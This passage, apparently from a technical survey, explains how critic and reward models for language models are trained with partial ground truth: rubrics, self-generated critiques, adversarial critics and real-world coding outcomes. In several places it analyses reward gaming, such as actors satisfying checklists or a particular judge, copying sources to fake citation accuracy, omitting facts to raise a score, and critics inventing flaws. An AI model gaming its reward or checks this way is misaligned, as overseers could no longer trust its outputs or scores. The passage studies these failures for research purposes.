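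Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, takes the task, the two answers and the critique, and predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. MetaRM is trained alongside the critic, because a fixed version became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. In an earlier experiment, giving the bonus on pairs with human critiques and using plain verdict rewards on the rest worked worse than giving no bonus.

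The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter critic's accuracy on all seven preference benchmarks, from an average of 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The researchers also used each critic as the reward model for training another model to write answers. On average, four language model judges preferred the answers from the model trained with the bonus critic 52.3% of the time, and those from the other model 39.4% of the time.

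Neither result shows directly that the critic's reasons improved. In a better test, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the same answers using each critic's comments and was told to change only what the comments called for. With the bonus critic, the share of programming problems solved rose from 82.3% to 87.2%, and the share of mathematics problems from 67.0% to 68.4%. The score on open-ended requests rose only from 6.6% to 7.0%. The bonus seems to produce more useful critiques, but the evidence is much stronger for code than for open-ended tasks.

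People's mistakes can still persist, because their critiques serve as the reference. A critic also gets no reward if it disagrees with the recorded preference, however good its reasons are. The researchers justify this by showing that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. But they identified flawed critiques by comparing them with ones that support the recorded preference, so a reasonable critique that supports a different preference would look flawed too. Readers may have good reasons to disagree about a short story, and the researchers warn that these critiques may not suit people from other regions or cultures.

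### Using fewer human labels

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, keep the preference labels but have the model write its own critiques. Their method, Critic-RM, works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer in a labeled pair and ends each critique with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The pair stays in the training data only if the preferred answer has the higher average score.
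3. The same model ranks the critiques and keeps the best two for each answer, or combines the critiques into summaries.
4. The model learns to write these critiques, and then to predict a reward from the answer and the critique together.

The ranking version reached 90.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Critic-RM's critiques were also more useful for correcting answers to reasoning problems. A smaller Llama model got 73.9% of the problems right after reading them, compared with 67.0% after reading critiques by the untrained 70B model.

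In place of ground truth, Critic-RM checks whether the average scores for a pair of answers agree with the preference label. Averaging ten scores makes a lucky match less likely, but the individual critiques go unchecked. A critique that invents a flaw in the losing answer lowers that answer's score and helps the pair pass. The model then selects or summarizes its own critiques, and the summaries favor the most common complaints. If it makes the same mistake in eight of ten critiques, that mistake will probably end up in the training data.

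*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trains an evaluator without preference labels by constructing pairs in which one answer should be worse. A model answers a request, then writes a related but different request and answers that one. If the original request is for advice on paying off a loan early, for example, the altered one might ask how to choose a loan. The second answer can be well written, but it should be worse for the original request. A model then writes 15 judgments of the pair, and the researchers train on one that prefers the first answer. The trained model writes the judgments for the next round.

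After five rounds, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. On MT-Bench, where people compared chat answers, the model's agreement with their choices rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The method seems to have improved the model's judgment of RewardBench's comparisons much more than its ability to predict which chat answers people prefer.

Requiring only one right verdict out of 15 is a weak test, because a judge that chose at random would pass it in 1 − 0.5^15, or more than 99.99%, of cases. The filter would then keep almost every pair, along with whatever reasons accompanied the lucky verdict. The worse answer in each constructed pair also fails because it addresses the wrong request, so a judge can do well by checking relevance and never learn to notice a false statistic. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, adds that repeated rounds could amplify the initial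 model's biases.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses neither labels nor constructed pairs. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt, then judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer earns more reward the more comparisons it wins, with an adjustment for length. These rewards also rank the answers, and each judgment earns +1 if it agrees with that ranking or −1 if it contradicts it.

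The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the reward for consistent judgments, it reached only 54.50%, so training the judge seems to account for much of the gain. But the benchmark measures the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts or reasons became more accurate.

SERL replaces ground truth with consistency, which can reinforce mistakes. If the judge picks the better answer in three of the four comparisons of every pair, the ranking is correct, 18 of the 24 judgments earn +1, and training discourages the other six. If the judge instead picks the worse answer three times out of four, the ranking is reversed, and training discourages the six correct judgments. A judge that is always wrong earns +1 every time, so GRPO does nothing to correct it. SERL reports one consistent bias of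 this kind, a preference for the second answer that the judge developed when the order of the answers was no longer reversed.

### Right verdicts and right reasons

Suppose one version of the file-path function has a security flaw, because it also opens files in "/safedir_old", and a second version doesn't. A critique that prefers the second version for its clearer variable names reaches the right verdict, so it gets the same reward as one that reports the flaw. This does no harm if the user only needs to choose a version. But a programmer who used the first critique to improve the flawed version would rename some variables and leave the flaw in place.

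A critique can also reach the right verdict for a sound reason and still be badly incomplete. One severe flaw in the losing answer is enough to settle the comparison, so the critic gets no extra reward for reporting a second one, or for reporting any flaw in the winning answer. The winning answer's flaws may matter most to someone who plans to use it.

Developers can test whether a stated reason affected the verdict by removing the difference it describes and asking the critic for a new verdict. If the critic still prefers the second function when both have the same variable names, something else decided the comparison, perhaps the security flaw that the critique didn't mention. But a false reason can pass this test. A critic that wrongly marks a function down for leaving the file open may well change its verdict once the function closes the file.

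## Rubrics and outside checks as substitutes for a reference answer

Developers can check more than the final verdict by replacing the question "Is this answer good?" with several smaller ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this approach, argues that splitting quality into criteria makes verification practical even where no automatic reward exists.

Suppose an actor has to write a four-sentence biography of Marie Curie and produces this: "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She had two daughters. She was fond of cycling." A score out of ten would be hard to justify, but a rubric with separate criteria is easier to apply:

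| Criterion | Who or what can settle it | This biography |
|---|---|---|
| It has exactly four sentences | A program that counts them | Passes |
| It gives the right birthplace | An encyclopedia | Fails, because she was born in Warsaw |
| It says what she discovered | A judge or rater who reads the text | Fails |
| It concentrates on what mattered most in her life | Readers, who may disagree | Probably fails |

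The program and a tool that looks up the birthplace are both validators, or outside checks. A reader has to check the third criterion, but this takes hardly any judgment. The fourth is still a matter of opinion, so the rubric reduces the subjective part of the question but doesn't remove it.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The models labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge checks each criterion, and the actor's reward is

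r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends the full 780 could still earn 1.0 for using the formula and 0.7 for using the patient's data, or 32% of the maximum reward. The reward is a weighted sum in which no single criterion can disqualify an answer, so points for smaller merits can partly offset a dangerous mistake.

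The researchers also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, although a single score leaves more room for style bias.

To see how much the rubric's source matters, they trained the same small model with different rewards. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
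|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

About two thirds of the gain over the plain judge came without a reference answer, which is encouraging for open-ended tasks. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists or this particular judge. In the main experiments, the best rubric method beat plain judge scores by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, but only up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

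A rubric can't penalize a flaw that none of its criteria covers. If the Curie biography replaced the sentence about cycling with an invented Olympic medal, its score on the rubric above wouldn't change. In a separate experiment, removing pitfall criteria, which should help with such errors, left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfall criteria are difficult to write because the writer has to predict the actor's mistakes.

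A rubric can also include criteria that nobody has verified. One of the science questions asks how "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The reference answer says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. From this, the language model wrote seven criteria, including one that requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work. An actor would get no credit for pointing out the mistake.

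### Deriving criteria from preferences

Preference data can supply criteria when there is no reference answer. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) shows a language model a preferred and a rejected answer and asks what distinguishes them. The model writes a rubric made up of "hard rules", which the request states explicitly, and "principles", which describe more general qualities. The same model then compares the two answers using the rubric, and *OpenRubrics* keeps the example only if the model picks the preferred answer.

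They used these examples to train one model to write rubrics and another to compare answers with them. Together, the two models averaged 70.1% on a set of preference benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best existing reward model of similar size. Qwen3-8B, the base for both models, scored 57.7% when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training.

In one test, the models judged answers to a request for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric-based model checked the length limit first and chose correctly. Two other reward models chose a longer answer that broke the limit, and one praised its detail.

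This also seems to reduce style bias in the actor. On Arena-Hard, an actor trained with the rubric-based model scored 52.9, below the 55.1 of an actor trained with Skywork, an ordinary reward model. With style control, the rubric-trained actor scored higher, at 53.1 against 50.3.

The filter can't detect a bias in the preferences themselves. If people preferred an answer because it was longer, a rubric that asks for "thorough detail" will predict their choice, so the filter will keep it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying data and models, especially on subjective or cultural questions.

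### Rubrics that change during training

An actor can learn to satisfy a fixed rubric without improving in other ways. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the rubrics while training an actor to write research reports. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes an initial rubric for each question. This rubric stays in use throughout training, but the model adds new criteria after reading several of the actor's reports on the same question. Positive criteria describe strengths or facts the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria describe bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

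The judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a report scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on three positive criteria of weight 1, and scores 1 on a criterion of weight −1 because it fully shows a bad habit. Its reward is (1.5 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.17.

Training raised the actor's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about the same as OpenAI Deep Research at 64.9. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the changing criteria, which added at most 2 points over the initial rubrics alone, though their advantage grew as training continued. Writing rubrics after a search also helped. In a shorter experiment that started from 54.7, the average rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, and 56.7 with rubrics written after one.

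The method also worked without a stronger model. After 1,000 training steps, the gain was 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model the actor was built from, wrote the criteria and judged the reports, and 5.7 points when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did. However, all four benchmarks also use rubrics, and Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

To limit the cost, the method keeps only the new criteria on which the reports' scores vary most. If a share p of the reports meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half of the reports meet it, 0.33 when one in eight fails it, and zero when they all fail. The method therefore ranks a rare severe flaw below a common minor one, and drops any criterion that every report fails.

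### A critic that chooses the criterion

All of these methods use the rubric to train the actor, without a critic. Kim and colleagues note that a rubric score also gives the actor little guidance on how to revise. *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to find the criterion that an answer is most likely to fail, and a validator then checks only that criterion.

The method starts from a strict definition of success, in which an answer is correct only if it meets every possible criterion. One failed criterion is enough to make it wrong, so there is no need to check the others once the critic has found it. With R(x, y, c) equal to 1 if answer y meets criterion c and 0 if it fails, the objective is

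max over π, min over κ of E[ R(x, y, c) ],

where π is the actor (which the paper calls the generator) and κ is the critic, which proposes the criterion c. The actor tries to raise the average and the critic tries to lower it. This is equivalent to checking every criterion only if the critic always finds a failure when there is one, which no real critic does.

One round of training on biographies works as follows:

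1. The actor writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic names the claim it considers most clearly wrong. In the one above, it might choose "born in Paris".
3. The validator confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cited, then checks it against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the actor 0. If the critic had wrongly objected to the prize in 1911, the actor would have earned 1 and the critic 0.
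5. DPO trains the actor to prefer biographies that survived the check to ones that failed. The critic proposes four claims per biography, and DPO trains it to prefer confirmed errors to rejected objections.

The first part of step 3 prevents the critic from inventing a false claim, attributing it to the biography, and earning a reward for finding it.

The researchers trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. FActScore is the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. These are the results for Qwen3-8B and biographies of eight sentences:

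| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | FActScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| General reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC's clearest benefit is that it needed less than a fifth as many checks as checking every claim. It was only slightly more accurate, and its biographies contained slightly fewer correct claims. FActScore was both the validator and the final measure, so the experiment can't reveal errors that FActScore misses.

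Another experiment tested whether the critic needs to keep learning. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, a fixed critic led to a slightly higher FActScore than an adaptive one (0.825 against 0.817), but the actor achieved this by saying less. Its biographies averaged 17.77 correct claims, compared with 21.58 under the adaptive critic and 19.62 before training. This is a risk whenever a validator checks only what a text says. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, a biography with 12 claims is free of errors 54% of the time, and one with 24 claims only 29% of the time. The adaptive critic avoided this problem in the experiment, but nothing in the reward requires the actor to include important facts.

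By the sixteenth round, about 60% of the adaptive critic's objections were to correct claims, compared with about 81% of the fixed critic's. This is partly because the prompt tells the critic to find exactly one error, even in a biography that has none. The adaptive critic was a useful opponent for training the actor, but someone who used it to check biographies would get mostly false alarms. For that use, it would need the option of reporting no error and a reward for choosing that option correctly.

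For code, the critic proposes an input that should make the program fail. The validator runs it through the program and a reference solution, and counts a failure if the outputs differ. The researchers had no human-written solutions, so they used model-written ones that had passed the dataset's tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, RLAC raised the average over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the tests. RLAC used 9% of the training problems and about 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

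The fixed critic again became less effective over three rounds, as the share of its inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. The adaptive critic's share stayed above 39%. The actor solved 91.5% of one benchmark's problems before training, 92.1% after training with the fixed critic, and 93.3% after training with the adaptive one. These differences are small, so the adaptive critic's steadier detection rate is stronger evidence in its favor than the final scores.

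### Outcomes that arrive later

Real use sometimes provides evidence that wasn't available when the critic made its judgment. OpenHands, which develops open-source coding agents, trained a critic on such evidence in March 2026. It divided its users' conversations into about 150,000 segments, each covering one request and the agent's work on it. Only a few percent of the segments had a label for whether the code was merged or for code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged code.

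*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* also learns from the other segments by adding 24 rubric features, such as "misunderstood intent", "insufficient testing" and "user frustration". OpenAI's o3 labeled these features from the conversation, including the user's next message if there was one, without seeing the outcome. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to predict both the features and the outcome. It produces probabilities instead of written explanations, but OpenHands can turn the probabilities into a short list for the agent, with entries such as "Insufficient Testing (82%)". The agent can then stop early or try again if its predicted chance of success is low.

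The table gives two measures of the critic. AUC is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the second measure, the critic picked one of eight attempts at each of 148 programming tasks from SWE-bench, and unit tests checked whether its choice worked.

| Training signal | AUC on real outcomes | Successful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45–0.48 | 45.6% |
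| Merges | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and rubric features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Code survival and rubric features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Training on benchmarks alone wasn't enough. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) also concludes that code survival is a better signal than merges, because survival gave an AUC of 0.69 and merges gave 0.58. But the two were almost equal without the rubric features, and the 0.69 depended on counting only fully surviving code as a success. Two other ways of using the survival labels with rubric features gave 0.51 and 0.54.

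The rubric features helped much more with choosing between attempts, although that experiment relied on unit tests, which most real tasks lack. Selecting training data by real outcomes worked better than selecting it by the critic's predictions of them. A coding model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench tasks after training on segments whose code had fully survived, 47.8% after training on segments the critic had selected, and 46.6% without this training.

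Even real outcomes are only partial ground truth. The faulty "/safedir" function might stay in use for years because nobody tries a similarly named directory, and a user might remove correct code because they changed their mind. Whether a project accepts a change is also a noisy signal. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged and said they would accept only 68% of them.

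Outcomes are even harder to interpret when the task is giving advice. If the bakery runs out of cash after following the memo, the owner learns this months later and can't tell from the loss which assumption was bad. The memo may also have been wrong even if the bakery does well.

### Where the ground truth went

It is tempting to say that these methods work without ground truth. It would be more accurate to say that they get it from somewhere other than a complete reference answer:

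| Method | What decides whether something is right | A flaw that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics | A reference answer, or the rubric writer's own knowledge | A false claim that no criterion covers |
| Liu and colleagues' rubrics | Recorded preferences | A flaw that people tend to like |
| Shao and colleagues' rubrics | Search results and a judge | A weakness shared by every sampled report |
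| *RLAC* on biographies | Wikipedia | An important omission |
| *RLAC* on code | Tests and the solutions that pass them | A bug that the reference solution shares |
| OpenHands' critic | What programmers later keep | A bug that nobody notices |

This is still progress, because a critic can check a birthplace against an encyclopedia even though there is no single correct biography. Rubrics can also help when ground truth exists. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that rubrics flagged unnecessary edits and missing edge cases in code that had passed its tests.

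A weak central argument is much harder to catch. Suppose an essay's conclusion is that a city should make its buses free. The essay includes everything on the rubric: the cost, the experience of three other cities, a serious objection and reliable sources. Its main evidence is that more people took the bus in those cities after fares ended. But all three cities doubled the number of buses at the same time, so the evidence hardly supports the conclusion, even though every claim is true.

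The rubric could include the criterion "the evidence supports the conclusion". A judge would then have to assess the whole argument, which is the difficult task that the rubric was supposed to break into smaller ones. The criterion "the essay considers whether these cities also added buses" is much easier to check, but whoever writes that criterion must already have found the flaw.

The researchers have partial answers to the problem of flaws that no criterion covers. Gunjal and colleagues let the judge weigh the criteria together in a single overall score, but the judge still has to detect the flaw. Shao and colleagues can add the missing criterion during training, but only if at least one sampled essay avoids the flaw and the model writing the criteria identifies the difference. OpenHands' researchers warn that their rubric may miss some kinds of failure and recommend keeping people involved.

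RLAC has the most direct answer, because its critic can propose any criterion and nobody has to list them in advance. The researchers expect the method to extend to stories and scientific writing. For the bus essay, a capable critic might ask about the extra buses, and a validator could confirm from transport records that the cities had added them. A judge would still have to decide whether this undermines the argument, and the critic would learn to raise whatever objections that judge accepts. The quality of the validator also matters. When the researchers replaced its decisions on biographies with random ones, training slightly lowered the actor's FActScore, from 0.619 to 0.607.
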